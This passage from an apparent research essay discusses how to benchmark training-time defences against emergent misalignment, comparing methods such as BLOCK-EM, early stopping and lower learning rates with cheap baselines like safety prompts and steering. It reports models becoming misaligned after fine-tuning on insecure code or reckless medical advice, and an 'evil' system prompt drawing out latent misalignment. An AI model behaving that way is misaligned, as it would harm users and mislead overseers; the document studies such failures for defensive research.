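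The threat model also determines which edits belong in the comparison, since a system prompt is a serious baseline only while the weights stay private. If a paper says only that its method is "safer", readers can't tell whether it means for a model with private weights or public ones.

Costs fall at different times. Training is expensive once, while a prompt adds a little to every request:

total cost = one-off cost + (number of requests × extra cost per request)

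If a training method costs $2,000 more than ordinary fine-tuning and a safety prompt adds a hundredth of a cent per request, the prompt becomes more expensive after 20 million requests. A small company may never reach that number, while a large one could pass it in a day. Delays need to be measured separately, since the computing bill doesn't include the time users spend waiting for a filter.

The one-off compute counted for each method should include preparation. BLOCK-EM requires training a misaligned model and searching it for features, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their features for Llama-3.1-8B, so later users of that model can skip both steps. Steering also requires preparation that is easy to overlook. Jørgensen and Hansen's search for labelled features takes up to a day on a high-end graphics processor for most forums, and it relies on an autoencoder that someone else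 trained.

### Cheap baselines inside training

A new training method should also be compared with simple changes to ordinary training, such as stopping earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and saved checkpoints of both. They chose as the stopping point the latest checkpoint at which the two versions did not differ significantly in alignment. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned between 75% and 100% of the narrow task by that point, and 93% on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it by step 8 of 40.

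Companies that fine-tune through an interface often can't save checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried a lower learning rate on GPT-4o instead. At 3% of the default rate, the alignment gap between insecure and secure training shrank by 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one lower rate, so a short search might find a better one.

These results favor early stopping a little, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the same alignment questions that they used to show it was safe. A second set of questions would help with this. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but small, and a larger sample would help detect it.

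Early stopping worked much less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after an average of 38.6% of the learning, as measured by the training loss, and no model completed 90% of the learning before it appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad medical advice, unlike insecure code, is so close to what the alignment questions measure that a model can't learn one without the other.

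The protection from early stopping can also be superficial. The researchers gave two of the models a system prompt telling them to be evil. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers when training had stopped early and 74% when it had run to the end. A version trained on secure code gave 36%, so early stopping had prevented most of the additional misalignment. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much more like its fully trained version, which suggests that most of its misalignment was still present and the prompt brought it out.

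Early stopping is therefore hard to beat on insecure code but a weak baseline for bad advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not include it among their four baselines. It might have failed on five of their six subjects, which are kinds of bad advice, but it could have been competitive on the sixth, vulnerable code. The comparison that kh4dien and colleagues made with training on fewer examples is close to such a test.

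### Should a cheap baseline be mandatory?

Beyer and colleagues want conferences to adopt mandatory guidelines for each subfield, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. They are concerned with reproducibility in general and don't propose a low-compute baseline for every training-time safety method. Extending their proposal to require one is an inference, as are most of the arguments for and against doing so.

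The best reason to require a post-hoc edit as a baseline is that it usually takes little extra work, given how the experiments work. Another reason, from Thaker and colleagues, is that simple baselines expose weak benchmarks.

Testing an edit can take far more compute than making it. With default settings, GCG takes 256,000 forward passes through the model to attack a single prompt, so each extra baseline would add more than 25 million passes for 100 prompts. Beyer and colleagues say small test sets are sometimes defensible, especially in universities, partly because strong attacks take so much compute. They also suggest using a small, fixed set for quick experiments and the full set for headline claims. A similar approach could work for baselines, with ordinary questions used to test all the edits and strong attacks used only on the best of them.

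Some edits are also unavailable to developers who can't access the model's weights, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out for repairs based on sparse autoencoders. Others require the developer to know what the problem is. A company that doesn't know how a dataset will affect its model can add safe examples to the data, but it can't subtract a vector for a problem it hasn't discovered.

It seems reasonable, though this is again an inference, to give the baseline the same access and information as the new method. BLOCK-EM starts from a misaligned model, so its baseline may use that model's bad answers to compute a vector. A method that needs no advance knowledge of the problem would be compared only with a general safety prompt. If it outperformed that prompt, it would have a real advantage over edits that need such knowledge.

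A more serious objection, which the history of AxBench supports, is that a badly run baseline can mislead readers more than a missing one, because they will take its poor result as evidence. Researchers who propose a method want it to beat the baseline, so a rule that only requires including one would reward carelessness. Reviewers can't easily tell whether someone spent an hour or a month on a baseline.

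Publishing the fine-tuned models, settings and answers would let anyone who doubts a baseline try to improve it. AxBench allowed this kind of correction. Other researchers were able to use the same benchmark to show that better features made sparse autoencoders more effective, even if their comparisons were not perfect. Such corrections are possible only if someone runs the comparison in the first place. This argument is an inference, and it holds only if other people have the time and computing power to check.

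A method can also be worth publishing for what it explains. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in commercial products, but they value it for testing what a feature represents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results are informative about which features drive misalignment, even if a prompt would have protected the model just as well. A random-feature control is more relevant than a safety prompt when the claim is about mechanism.

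As another reason for caution, Beyer and colleagues point out that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generators improved quickly while researchers were still criticising the standard scores. But poor measurements are probably more dangerous in safety research, because people can't see whether a model will misbehave later the way they can see whether a picture looks better.

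They also warn that researchers ignore general rules that don't fit their work. A requirement that depended on what a paper claims would be easier to defend than one that covered every paper. Anyone who recommends a training method for practical use would have to test it against the best cheap post-hoc edit available to the same developer, or explain why no such edit exists. A paper that claims only to explain how misalignment arises could omit the comparison, unless it also recommends its method as a defence.
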